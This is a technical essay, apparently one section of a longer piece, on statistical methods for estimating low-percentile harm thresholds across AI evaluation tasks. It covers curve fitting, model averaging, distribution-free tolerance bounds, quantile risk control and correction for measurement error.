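F(x) = 1 / [1 + (b/x)^c]^k

F(x) is the share of tasks with thresholds up to x, b sets the scale, and c and k set the shape. When k = 1, the curve is log-logistic. Australia and New Zealand adopted the three-parameter distribution in 2000 but now use the log-logistic when they have data for fewer than eight species, because that is too little data to fit three parameters.

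Tests of fit help little with small samples. Fox and colleagues give six toxicity values for which the log-normal, log-logistic, Weibull and gamma distributions all look plausible. Larger samples are more informative. Hickey cites an analysis of a Dutch database in which most substances with enough data were consistent with a log-normal distribution. No comparable collection of harm thresholds exists for AI tasks, so the log-normal distribution is a convenient starting point whose fit to them is unproven.

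### Averaging several curves

Instead of choosing one curve, an evaluator can average several and give more weight to those that fit better. The usual measure is the Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples:

AICc = 2p − 2 ln L + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here p is the number of parameters, L the maximum likelihood and n the number of tasks. A lower value is better, and the terms in p penalise complexity. If Δᵢ is the difference between curve i's AICc and the lowest one, its weight is

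wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2).

The weights in the table come from this formula. The gamma curve fits worst of the four but still gets 16% of the weight, because ten tasks are barely enough to distinguish the curves. Adding the Burr type III curve would change little, because its weight would be about 3%. Its extra parameter raises the penalty by 4.3 points and hardly improves the fit.

The evaluator then averages the four curves point by point and finds where the combined curve reaches 5%, which for the ten tasks is 12.1 runs. Averaging the four fifth percentiles directly would give 12.7 runs, where the combined curve is at 5.2%. Thorley, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe in *ssdtools v2* how they removed this inconsistency from a widely used software package, whose earlier versions averaged the separate percentiles.

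The result also depends on which curves are included. Fox and colleagues warn that including two curves of nearly the same shape counts that shape twice. In their example, two identical fits and a slightly worse third have weights of 0.384, 0.384 and 0.233. Leaving out one of the duplicates lowers the total weight of their shape from 0.768 to 0.622. Thorley and colleagues' boron example may have this problem. The Weibull and gamma curves fit almost equally well and have weights of 0.357 each, so together they have 71% of the total weight. For the ten tasks, dropping the gamma curve raises the averaged estimate from 12.1 to 13.7 runs.

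### A test on 35 chemicals

Iwasaki and Yanagihara (2025), in *Comparison of model-averaging and single-distribution approaches to estimating species sensitivity distributions*, tested whether averaging across distributions improves the estimate. They selected 35 chemicals, 31 of them pesticides or other biocides, with short-term toxicity results for more than 50 species each. They used the fifth percentile of each complete data set as the reference HC5, taking it directly from the values without fitting a curve. For each chemical, they drew 1,000 random subsamples of 15 species from at least three taxonomic groups. They then estimated each subsample's HC5 with each of five distributions (log-normal, log-logistic, Burr type III, Weibull and gamma) and with a weighted average of all five.

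They expected averaging to reduce the large errors, but it did not reduce them compared with using the log-normal, log-logistic or Burr type III curve alone. The table shows the error as the estimate divided by the reference HC5, converted from their logarithmic results, which are averages over the 35 chemicals.

| Method | Low estimate (2.5th percentile) | Median estimate | High estimate (97.5th percentile) |
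|---|---|---|---|
| Model averaging | 0.16 | 0.87 | 5.0 |
| Log-normal alone | 0.25 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

For the worst chemical, the high estimate was about 160 times the reference with averaging and 100 times with the log-normal curve. Subsamples of five and ten species led to the same conclusion about the methods. The estimates depended far more on which species were in the subsample than on the choice between averaging and a log-normal curve.

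The Weibull and gamma distributions tended to give lower estimates, as they do for the ten tasks. These estimates were usually too cautious, but for the insecticide dimethoate, the gamma curve's median estimate was the closest to the reference. The Weibull curve fitted the complete dimethoate data best, so a good overall fit does not guarantee a good estimate of the fifth percentile. For the median chemical, the procedure for fitting the Burr type III distribution failed in 439 of the 1,000 subsamples, and Iwasaki and Yanagihara had to leave those cases out.

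The reference values are themselves uncertain because, with 50 species, the fifth percentile depends mainly on the two or three most sensitive. Some of the apparent error may therefore come from the reference values. For AI tasks, the study supports starting with a log-normal or log-logistic curve and using averaging mainly as a check. It gives no reason to expect averaging to make up for having few tasks.

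The largest overestimates tended to come from chemicals whose data suggested two groups of species. The median estimates for aniline, an industrial chemical, were four to eight times the reference with every method. Five results for water fleas were much lower than the rest, and Iwasaki and Yanagihara think the overestimates came from subsamples that lacked these five results.

### When tasks fall into two groups

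AI tasks could follow the same pattern. Suppose that 10% of tasks are very vulnerable, with thresholds around 10 runs, and the other 90% are nearly harmless, with thresholds around 3,200. Within each group, thresholds are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The true fifth percentile is the middle of the vulnerable group, 10 runs. A single log-normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the whole population gives an estimate of 83 runs, by which point almost all the vulnerable tasks have passed their thresholds. Also, 35% of random samples of ten tasks would include no vulnerable tasks, and the typical estimate from those samples would be about 1,000 runs.

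If only 3% of tasks are vulnerable, the error goes the other way and the estimate is too cautious. The true fifth percentile is now in the nearly harmless group, at about 770 runs, but the vulnerable tasks widen the fitted curve and lower its estimate to 370. A user couldn't tell from either figure that 3% of tasks have thresholds around 10 runs.

A very safe task can also distort the estimate. If the safest of the ten tasks became 25 times safer, raising its threshold to 100,000 runs, the standard deviation would rise to 1.05 and the estimated fifth percentile would fall from 15.5 runs to 6.4, even though no task had become less safe. The fitted curve is symmetric, so a wider spread at the top also makes the curve wider at the bottom. The EPA's 1985 method largely avoids this by fitting a log-triangular distribution to the four values nearest the fifth percentile, which in small data sets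 are the four lowest. It gives about 9.5 runs for the ten tasks, with or without the change to the safest one, but it relies on only four measurements.

When one group of species is much more sensitive, a common remedy is to fit a curve to that group alone. Rizzi and colleagues argue that protecting the sensitive species also protects the others. In the example with 10% vulnerable tasks, this would give 3.2 runs, a value that 5% of the vulnerable tasks but only 0.5% of all tasks fall below. The evaluator should define the group by something other than its results, such as whether the agent can delete files, because a few low values produced by chance could otherwise look like a separate group.

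A mixture distribution keeps all the data, fits a separate curve to each group and estimates the share of tasks in each. Fox and colleagues fitted one to toxicity data for photosynthesising and non-photosynthesising organisms. A single log-logistic curve gave an HC5 of 1.09, the photosynthesising group alone gave 0.37, and the mixture gave 1.81. The mixture's HC5 is higher than the other two, although the paper says a mixture's HC5 lies between them. As the two invented populations show, the correct value can be above or below the single-curve estimate.

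With ten tasks, a mixture is rarely practical. Two log-normal curves and a mixing share need five parameters, for which AICc adds a penalty of 25 points, compared with 5.7 for a single log-normal curve. To get equal weight, the mixture would have to make the data more than 15,000 times as probable as the single curve does. An evaluator who suspects two groups of tasks therefore needs more tasks from the vulnerable group and an estimate of how common such tasks are in the population.

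## How sure can one be with few tasks?

With ten tasks, the best estimate of the fifth-percentile threshold is 15.5 runs, but an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the threshold is above about 1.8. The 15.5 is a *point estimate*, which makes no allowance for chance in which tasks the evaluator tested. In random samples of ten from a log-normal population, such an estimate is higher than the true fifth percentile about 54% of the time, so a user who treated it as a safe limit would usually be wrong.

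The 1.8 is a *tolerance bound*, a limit that lies below a stated percentile of the population with a stated confidence. A confidence of 95% means that if many evaluators each tested ten random tasks and calculated a bound this way, 95% of their bounds would lie below the true fifth percentile.

Tolerance bounds are easy to confuse with confidence limits. NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals for Normal Data*, a software manual, explains that a confidence interval usually concerns a parameter such as the mean, while a tolerance interval concerns a proportion of the distribution. Proschan showed in 1952 that limits for the mean, for a share of the population on average, and for a share with a stated confidence all take the form of a mean and a multiple of the standard deviation, but with different multiples. For the ten tasks, the one-sided versions are far apart:

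- The geometric mean of all thresholds in the population is above 94 runs, with 95% confidence.
- On average over repeated samples, 5% of tasks have thresholds below a limit calculated like this one, which is 9.7 runs.
- The fifth percentile is above 1.8 runs, with 95% confidence.

A hospital could reasonably rely on the 9.7 figure if it is about to use the system on one new task drawn at random from the same population. If it needs assurance about the whole population of tasks, the relevant figure is 1.8.

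### Where the factor k comes from

The point estimate subtracts 1.645 standard deviations from the mean of the logarithms. The tolerance bound subtracts more:

log₁₀(bound) = m − k s

If the population's mean and standard deviation are μ and σ, the true fifth percentile is μ − 1.645σ, and k has to satisfy

P(m − k s ≤ μ − 1.645σ) = 0.95.

Moving the terms around and multiplying by √n/σ puts this condition in a form that no longer depends on μ or σ:

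P[(Z + 1.645√n) / √(V/(n − 1)) ≤ k√n] = 0.95

Z is the standardised error in the sample mean and has a standard normal distribution. V is (n − 1)s²/σ² and has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The ratio follows a *noncentral t distribution*, rather than the ordinary t distribution, because a constant is added to Z in the numerator. The factor k is the 95th percentile of this noncentral distribution divided by √n. For ten tasks the constant is 5.20 and the 95th percentile is 9.21, so k is 9.21/3.162, or 2.911. The bound is 2.40 − 2.911 × 0.735 = 0.26 on the logarithmic scale, which is 1.8 runs.

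The standard error of the estimated percentile is roughly s√[1/n + 1.645²/(2(n − 1))], or 0.37 for the ten tasks. About 60% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the standard deviation and the rest from uncertainty about the mean. Ten tasks give a fair estimate of the typical threshold but a much poorer estimate of how widely thresholds vary, which heavily affects the tail.

The table gives k for a 95% bound on the fifth percentile. The third column shows what the bound would be if each sample had the same mean and standard deviation as the ten tasks. The last column gives the chance that the lowest threshold in the sample lies below the true fifth percentile, whatever the distribution.

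| Tasks | k | Bound, runs | Chance that the lowest threshold is below the fifth percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.203 | 0.2 | 23% |
| 10 | 2.911 | 1.8 | 40% |
| 20 | 2.396 | 4.4 | 64% |
| 30 | 2.220 | 5.9 | 79% |
| 100 | 1.927 | 9.6 | 99% |

As the number of tasks grows, k approaches 1.645 and the bound approaches the point estimate. Going from five tasks to 20 raises the bound from 0.2 runs to 4.4, but going from 20 to 100 only about doubles it. With five tasks, one cannot rule out that more than 5% of tasks have at least a 50% chance of causing harm on the first run.

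An evaluator who accepts 90% confidence can use a k of 2.355 for ten tasks, which gives a lower bound of 4.7 runs. The corresponding calculation for an upper limit gives about 45 runs at 95% confidence, so the true fifth percentile could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 45 runs.

All these figures assume a log-normal distribution. In the invented population where 10% of tasks are vulnerable, the typical "95%" bound from a sample that contains none of them is about 430 runs, while the true fifth percentile is 10 runs. The bound therefore fails in at least 35% of samples instead of 5%.

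### A bound that assumes no distribution

The lowest threshold in the sample can serve as a bound without any assumed curve. Each independently drawn task has a 95% chance of a threshold above the fifth percentile, so the chance that all n do is 0.95^n. The lowest of them therefore lies below the fifth percentile with probability

1 − 0.95^n.

The chance that a random sample of n tasks includes at least one from the lowest 5% is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten tasks, 94.9% for 58 and 95.2% for 59. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence without assuming a distribution therefore needs at least 59 tasks. For the first percentile, the minimum is 299.

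The idea goes back to the American statistician Samuel Wilks, who published on tolerance limits in 1941. According to the biographical entry *Wilks, S. S*, he developed them after Walter Shewhart, a pioneer of quality control, asked for ways to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts. *Wilks tolerance limit sample sizes* summarises his equation, which gives the number of observations needed for the lowest and highest to enclose a desired proportion of any continuous population with a specified probability. For 95% of the population and 95% probability, that number is 93. The 59-task rule is the one-sided version.

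With more tasks, the evaluator can use a less extreme value. Kirkpatrick, who tabulated sample sizes for both the normal and the distribution-free case, defines the lower limit as the mth smallest value in the sample. Murphy (1948), in *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits*, charted the general relation for samples of up to 500. For the fifth percentile it reads

1 − confidence = I₀.₉₅(n − m + 1, m),

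where I is the incomplete beta function. With m = 1 the right-hand side is just 0.95^n. The second-lowest threshold becomes a valid 95% bound at 93 tasks and the third-lowest at 124, so an evaluator with 100 tasks would use the second-lowest.

With 59 tasks, a bound that assumes no distribution is moderately looser than one that does. If the tasks came from a log-normal population with the mean and spread of the example, their lowest threshold would typically be about 5 runs, while the normal-theory bound would be about 8. But the lowest threshold remains a valid bound in the population with two groups.

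With only ten tasks, the same reasoning gives 95% confidence that the lowest threshold is below the 26th percentile, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. So we can conclude with that confidence, without assuming any curve, that at most about 26% of tasks have thresholds below 15.8 runs, but ten tasks are too few to show that the share is at most 5%.

### Why resampling does not help

The *bootstrap* is a popular way to estimate uncertainty without a formula. The evaluator draws ten tasks at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the percentile. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the results approximates how much the percentile would vary across new samples from the population.

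The bootstrap fails badly for a low percentile of ten values. The fifth percentile of ten values, taken directly from the data, is the lowest value. Task 1, which has the lowest threshold in the example, appears in 65% of resamples, and in most of the others the lowest is task 2 or task 3. No resample can contain a threshold below task 1's, so the bootstrap's lower limit is 15.8 runs, and drawing more resamples would not lower it. Because 15.8 runs is the lowest of ten thresholds, the true confidence that it lies below the fifth percentile is 40%.

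Fitting a log-normal curve to each resample does better, because the curve extends below the data. For the ten tasks, a normal approximation puts the 95% lower limit at about 6 runs, more than three times the exact bound of 1.8. The limit of 6 corresponds to a k of about 2.2, which gives roughly 80% confidence. The resamples understate the uncertainty partly because they repeat some tasks and omit others, so their standard deviations tend to be too small. With 200 tasks, around ten would lie below the fifth percentile and the bootstrap would be much more reliable.

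### Bounding the whole distribution

Wilks's rule covers one percentile, chosen in advance. An evaluator may also want a limit on the average harm over the worst 5% of tasks, or on several percentiles at once. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) obtains such limits by bounding the entire distribution function of *losses*, numbers that are higher for worse outcomes. If a task's loss is its harm rate, the percentile of interest is the 95th.

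The distribution function F(x) is the share of tasks in the population with a loss of x or less. If losses are continuous, the share at or below the ith smallest of n observed losses follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, whatever the shape of F. With ten observed tasks, one can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the population has losses no greater than the highest observed loss. For the second-highest, the figure is 61%. For all ten bounds, one per observed loss, to hold together with 95% confidence, each has to be somewhat weaker.

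Joining these limits gives a step function that lies below F everywhere, with 95% confidence. Fewer tasks then have large losses than the step function implies, so a percentile read off it is an upper limit for the true percentile. Averaging these upper limits over the worst part of the distribution gives an upper limit for the tail average. Because the limits all hold at once, an auditor can choose a different percentile or tail average afterwards without invalidating the guarantee.

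With ten tasks, the step function reaches at most 74% before the largest possible loss, so the upper limit for the 95th percentile is a harm rate of 100%. The worst five tasks in the example have an average harm rate of 1.6%, but the upper limit for the average over the worst half of tasks is about 54%, because the method must allow for up to 26% of tasks causing harm on every run.

The choice of step function also affects how tight the guarantee is. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method allows the same error at every loss, which makes its bound loose in the tail. The Berk–Jones method adapts the allowance to the beta distributions, and Snell and colleagues added a version that ignores losses too small to affect the target. They tested the methods on image labelling over 1,000 random trials, at 95% confidence. For the tail average, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov method guaranteed only a loss below 0.971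 out of a maximum of 1, while the new version guaranteed a loss below 0.419. The loss on test data was about 0.21. For a single percentile, using one sorted loss, as in Wilks's rule, gave the best guarantee (0.166, against 0.179 for Berk–Jones).

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied this framework to language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. They compared 20 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, on 3,500 user queries. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of each response. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of responses score 0.05 or lower. The prompt with the best average helpfulness score failed this requirement on separate test data. The method chose the most helpful of the prompts whose upper limits met the requirement, and that prompt also met it on the test data. Each query here counts as a task and has a single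 response, so the result limits the toxicity of responses but does not directly measure harm over repeated runs.

### The occupancy method of 2026

Bounding the whole distribution tends to make each particular limit too cautious. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, September 2026) proposes calculating the limit for the chosen risk measure directly, based on where a future batch of m losses may fall relative to the n losses already observed.

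The observed losses divide the scale into n + 1 intervals. If all n + m losses are independent draws from one distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely. It follows that every possible set of counts, x₀ losses in the lowest interval, x₁ in the next and so on, has the same probability:

P(N₀ = x₀, …, Nₙ = xₙ) = m! n! / (m + n)!

With two observed and two future losses, there are six possible sets of counts, each with probability one sixth. For each set, the method moves every future loss to the top of its interval and calculates the risk measure. The bound is the value that the risk measure does not exceed in 90% or 95% of the sets, depending on the chosen confidence level. When there are too many sets to list, a computer samples them at random.

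The experiments covered finding polyps in medical images, labelling objects in photographs and recognising emotions in Reddit comments. The loss was the share of correct pixels or labels that the model missed. Each of the 1,000 trials used 200 observed losses to choose the model's settings and 500 to test them. The target was to keep the risk at or below 0.4 with 90% confidence. On the photographs, with the average of the 85th to 95th percentiles as the risk measure, the Berk–Jones method kept the risk within 0.4 in every trial, but the risk was on average 0.309 away from that limit. The occupancy method stayed within the limit in 90.4% of trials and reduced the average gap to 0.066. On the Reddit comments, the gap fell only from 0.398 to 0.254. A rival method based on large-sample theory kept the tail average within the limit in only about 84% of trials.

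Shi and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for any finite number of observed losses. Their proof concerns the risk of the next m cases, so a claim about the whole population requires letting m grow very large. The proof also has a gap for averages, including tail averages, because it treats the sets of counts as equally likely even after the observed losses are known, when this is true only beforehand. For example, for the average of two future losses after observing two, with all losses uniformly distributed, one step in the proof requires a probability of at least 50%, but the actual probability is about 40%. The bound may still be valid, since moving every loss up leaves some slack, and the experiments are consistent with that. A single percentile avoids the problem because its bound is always the observed loss of a fixed rank.

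The new method therefore doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed for the fifth-percentile threshold. With a very large future batch, its bound on a single percentile is the same sorted value that Wilks's rule would select, so 95% confidence still requires 59 tasks. Its advantage is in bounding tail averages and ranges of percentiles.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these methods, including the normal-theory bound, assume each task's loss or threshold is observed without error. A bound calculated from estimated harm rates therefore needs a separate correction for measurement error before it applies to the true rates. Similarly, the toxicity guarantee in *Prompt Risk Control* applies to the classifier's scores, even if the classifier is wrong.

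Like a fitted curve, the guarantees require the tasks to be independent draws from the population of interest. A set of 59 tasks with many near-copies does not satisfy the 59-task rule, and correlated tasks need wider bounds. Shi and colleagues leave to future work the case where conditions change between testing and use.

Zollo and colleagues tested one such change. They had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary queries and wanted an upper limit on the median toxicity of unscored responses to 38,961 deliberately harmful queries. The limit from the ordinary queries was 0.00078, but the median on test data was 0.00083, so the guarantee failed. They then resampled the ordinary queries so that those resembling the harmful ones appeared more often, and allowed for uncertainty in the resemblance. The new limit held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the actual value. This correction assumes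 that a query has the same distribution of losses in both settings and that the ordinary data contain enough queries like the harmful ones. Applying it to a population of AI tasks would require a sample of the tasks people actually give the system, but not measurements of harm on those tasks.

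## What does measurement error do to a low percentile?

Measurement error usually makes the estimated fifth-percentile threshold too low, because it makes tasks look more different from one another than they are. In the ten-task example, allowing for this error raises the estimate from 15.5 runs to about 24. Testing more tasks does not remove this bias, although it does make an estimated mean more accurate.

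Suppose each estimated log threshold is the true value plus an independent error that averages zero. The variances then add:

observed variance = τ² + v

Here τ² is the between-task variance and v is the error variance. High and low errors partly cancel in the mean of the ten logarithms, so they contribute only 0.4/√10, or 0.13, to its standard error. With 1,000 tasks, they would contribute 0.013. But each new estimate has its own error of the same typical size, so the variance of the estimates would still approach τ² + v.

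The ten estimates have a variance of 0.54. Each has a standard error of 0.4, so the error variance is 0.16. Subtracting it leaves a between-task variance of 0.38, which is a standard deviation of 0.616. The corrected 5th percentile is 2.40 − 1.645 × 0.616 = 1.39 on the logarithmic scale, or 24 runs. The uncorrected figure was 15.5 runs. On the corrected curve, only 2.5% of tasks have thresholds below that, so the uncorrected figure estimates the 2.5th percentile.

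*Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) uses the same subtraction for trials with many sites and few participants at each. In such trials, estimates can differ substantially between sites even when the treatment works about equally well at all of them.

Jochmans and Weidner (2018), in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*, derive the bias without assuming a normal distribution. It shrinks in proportion to the number of measurements per unit, here runs per task, while the random error of the percentile depends mainly on the number of tasks. A large test suite with few runs per task can therefore give a narrow interval around the wrong value. If the true values are normal with mean μ, the bias in a percentile q is approximately

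(v / 2τ²) × (q − μ),

which is negative below the median. (One sentence in the paper reverses the sign, but the formula is right.) For the ten tasks it gives −0.21, close to the exact difference of −0.19.

The same paper offers a correction that needs no standard errors. The evaluator splits each task's runs in half, estimates the percentile from each half and from all the runs, then doubles the full estimate and subtracts the average of the two estimates from the halves. For the ten tasks, halving the runs would double the error variance to 0.32 and lower the typical percentile to 10.6 runs. On the logarithmic scale, the correction gives 2 × 1.19 − 1.02 = 1.36, or 23 runs.

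### Why the best estimates of single tasks give the wrong percentile

An evaluator who wants the best estimate for one task would pull it towards the mean. Task 1 has the lowest estimate of the ten, and part of the reason is probably bad luck in its runs. The usual formula is

adjusted estimate = mean + S × (estimate − mean), with S = τ² / (τ² + v).

*The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026), a paper on trials at several sites, shows that S is also the reliability of the estimate, or the share of its variance that reflects real differences. For the ten tasks, S is 0.38/0.54, or 0.70, and task 1's threshold rises from 16 runs to 36.

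Adjusting all ten tasks this way and taking the fifth percentile of the results gives 35 runs, which is too high.

| Method | Standard deviation | Fifth percentile, runs | Share of tasks below it on the corrected curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 0.735 | 15.5 | 2.5% |
| Error variance subtracted | 0.616 | 24 | 5% |
| Estimates pulled towards the mean | 0.517 | 35 | 8.4% |

The adjusted estimates vary too little because each is an average over the values that the task's threshold might have. The between-task variance of 0.38 is the sum of the variance of the adjusted estimates, 0.27, and the remaining uncertainty about each task, 0.11. Taking a percentile of the adjusted estimates leaves out the remaining uncertainty.

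Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, explain that no single set of estimates can be best for all three of the individual values, their ranking and their distribution. The constrained Bayes estimates of Louis and Ghosh are one compromise. They stretch the adjusted estimates away from the mean until they have the right spread. In the example, this multiplies each distance from the mean by √0.70, or 0.84, instead of 0.70, which gives task 1 a threshold of 25 runs. Shen and Louis's method estimates the distribution and the ranks, then assigns the values of the distribution to the tasks in rank order. Lockwood's *triple_goal* provides software for both methods.

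If only the distribution across tasks matters, we don't need a single estimate for each task. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006) averages the full distributions of plausible values for all units, which here are tasks, and a percentile can be read from that average. For the ten tasks, this gives about 26 runs, slightly more than the 24 from the fitted normal curve, because the average describes the ten tested tasks while the curve describes the population they came from. Lee also treats these as separate quantities to estimate.

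### Recovering the true distribution from noisy estimates

*Deconvolution* means recovering the distribution of true values from noisy measurements. The simplest version subtracts the error variance from the variance of the measurements. This is enough when the true values are normally distributed, because their mean and variance then determine every percentile.

More flexible versions let the data influence the shape of the curve. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Efron, 2014) describes methods that model the unseen distribution with an adjustable family of curves. *Empirical Bayes for Large-scale Randomized Experiments* (2020) estimates the distribution of true effects in experiments at Amazon both with a spectral method and with a mixture of three normal curves. *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* (Paddock, Ridgeway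 and colleagues, 2006) uses flexible distributions to estimate individual values, ranks and the distribution together.

Estimating the distribution flexibly requires many tasks because noise blurs its details. With a standard error of 0.4, a ripple in the true distribution that repeats with every tenfold increase in runs keeps only 4% of its height in the distribution of estimates. The chance variation in that height is around 1/√n for n tasks, so the evaluator would need well over 500 tasks to see the ripple. A ripple half as wide would keep about three millionths of its height and require tens of billions of tasks. The lower tail is especially hard to recover because it contains few tasks and its shape depends on such details. An evaluator with ten tasks therefore has to assume a shape for the distribution. Jochmans and Weidner note that deconvolution estimators converge very slowly and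 can perform poorly in small samples.

When standard errors differ between tasks, as they usually do, the evaluator subtracts the average of the squared standard errors. If five of the ten tasks had an error variance of 0.04 and the other five 0.28, the average would still be 0.16 and the corrected percentile would still be 24 runs. But S would be 0.90 for the precise tasks and 0.58 for the others, so their individual estimates would need different adjustments. Lee's overall index of informativeness summarises reliability using the geometric mean of the error variances, here 0.106. Subtracting this mean instead of 0.16 would remove too little noise.

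If every task has the same number of runs, the least safe tasks produce the largest number of harmful outcomes, so their estimates have the smallest errors. After 1,000 runs, task 1 would have about 43 harmful outcomes and a standard error of 0.07, while task 10 would usually have no harmful outcomes. If a percentile is taken directly from the sorted estimates, its bias depends on the error near that percentile and how quickly the error changes there, so the average error over all tasks could be misleading. Weighting tasks by their apparent precision is also risky, because a task that produces extra harm by chance gets a lower estimated threshold and a smaller standard error, and therefore more weight.

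### Adding noise in order to remove it

Companies that run thousands of online *A/B tests*, each comparing two versions of a product, have a similar problem because the measured improvements include a lot of noise. *Estimating the True Effect Size Distribution with SIMEX* adapts a method called simulation extrapolation to recover the distribution of true improvements. The method adds more noise to the results, records how each percentile moves, fits a curve to the movement and extends the curve back to zero noise to estimate the true percentile.

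In an example from Li and colleagues, true effects and measurement errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true fifth percentile is −1.64, but in the noisy data it is −2.33, and doubling the standard deviation of the errors moves it to −3.68. Extending a straight line through the two noisy values back to zero noise gives −0.97, which is much too close to the mean because the relationship is curved. Li and colleagues found that the quadratic curve usually used for this extrapolation also performed poorly. They replaced it with curves that give the right answer for a chosen family of distributions, and added a constraint that keeps the percentiles in order.

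In this example the method performed nearly as well as one that assumes a parametric model. Because this is a simple normal example, it provides limited evidence that the method is accurate in the tail. For AI tasks, the evaluator would also have to know the size of the error, and the extrapolation would struggle to recover fine detail, as other forms of deconvolution do.

### Estimating the tasks and their distribution together

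Subtracting 0.16 from 0.54 treats both numbers as if they were exact, but ten tasks give only a rough estimate of the variance. A *hierarchical model* estimates each task's value and the distribution across tasks together, and carries the uncertainty through to the percentile. For task j, with estimated log threshold y_j and error variance v_j, the model is

y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, v_j)
θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

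The first line describes measurement error around the true log threshold θ_j, and the second describes the variation between tasks. In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator also gives μ and τ *prior distributions*, which describe the values that are plausible before the test. Combining these with the data gives a *posterior distribution*. The evaluator draws thousands of pairs of μ and τ from it, calculates μ − 1.645τ for each pair, and converts the result to runs. The median of these results is a point estimate of the fifth-percentile threshold, and the value that 95% of them exceed is a lower limit.

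For the ten tasks, with a uniform prior on the logarithm of the total variance, the median is about 22 runs, and 5% of the draws exceed about 80. The correction raises the point estimate by more than half, but it raises the lower limit only from 1.8 runs to about 2.5, because most of the uncertainty comes from having so few tasks.

A model can also use the harm counts directly:

harmful runs_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j)
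logit(p_j) ~ Normal(a, b²)

The 95th percentile of harm rates has a logit (log-odds) of a + 1.645b, and the usual formula converts that rate to a threshold. This version needs no separate standard errors, and a task with no harmful runs can stay in the data.

### HiBayES and its three examples

The UK AI Security Institute has published a framework of this kind for AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on success rates and reports means rather than low percentiles.

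In the first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated success rates of 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). It put overall performance midway between the two domains, whereas pooling the answers would give 78% because most of the questions test reasoning.

The 95% intervals reported by Luettgau and colleagues are nearly the same as the conventional ones for these data, which are 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. They emphasise that their intervals are wider than the standard errors from conventional analysis, but any 95% interval would be, because it extends about two standard errors on each side. With thousands of questions per domain, a hierarchical model has little effect on the domain estimates. It should help more when each task has only a few runs.

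The second example compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, two for coding and two for reasoning. The hierarchical model and conventional tests gave similar differences.

The third is closer to the problem of harm across tasks. Four language models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task and several levels of reasoning effort for two of the models, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks, the agents either succeeded every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model, which allows for extra variation in success rates, predicted the results better. According to this model, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at all three difficulty levels and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

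If harm rates clustered at the extremes in the same way, a single normal curve could fit the lower tail badly even after a perfect correction for noise. The evaluator would need to calculate percentiles from the whole fitted distribution, including the extra beta variation, and check whether simulated results resemble the real ones.

### Sharing what is known about the grader

Measurement error also comes from correcting an automated grader with only a few human labels per task. If the grader makes similar mistakes on many tasks, the evaluator can estimate them using data from all the tasks. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proposes a way to do this that still gives each task its own correction.

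The study asked whether language models answer election questions differently when a user mentions a race or a political party. It covered three models and 72 tasks. Each task compared a model's answers to 186 questions under two versions of the prompt. People rated how similar the answers were in meaning for 40 questions per task, with five ratings each, for a total of 14,400 ratings from 5,760 participants. GPT-5-mini rated every pair of answers.

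For each task, the method learns from the other 71 how the grader's scores relate to human scores. It uses a curve that can bend but never falls as the grader's score rises. It then adjusts the grader's scores with this curve and corrects the remaining bias with the task's own labels:

estimate = average human score on labelled items + average adjusted score on all items − average adjusted score on labelled items

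Even if the curve is wrong for this task, the difference between the last two terms averages to zero over random choices of labelled items, so the estimate remains unbiased, though it is less precise.

Emmenegger and colleagues prove that sharing a straight-line adjustment cannot improve precision in large samples once the evaluator has chosen the best weight for the grader on each task, so any gain has to come from a curved relationship. A grader that only answers "harmful" or "harmless" cannot reveal a curve, because it gives two values and a straight line can always connect two points. An evaluator who wants to gain from this kind of sharing should therefore ask the grader for a score with several levels.

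Human scores were available for only part of the data, so the researchers also ran a test that treated GPT-5-mini's ratings as the truth and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The shared method had the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. But with few labels, every method's intervals contained the true value less often than they should. This happened because the grader's weight was chosen from the same few labels, and fixing the weight at one improved the coverage. The researchers therefore used that fixed weight in the human study, where they could compare interval widths but not check coverage.

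Rare harm would be harder to measure. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 40 contains none 67% of the time, and the standard interval is then unreliable. Sharing information across tasks can reduce the error variance of each task's estimate, but the evaluator still has to subtract the remaining error variance before estimating a low percentile.

### Objections to the correction

The correction usually makes a system look safer, which gives its developer a reason to favour it. But the uncorrected figure depends on how much testing the system received, so of two equally safe systems, the one with fewer runs per task would seem less safe. An evaluator who needs a cautious limit can report the uncorrected lower bound of 1.8 runs beside the corrected estimate because, if the true thresholds are log-normal, noise only makes that bound more cautious.

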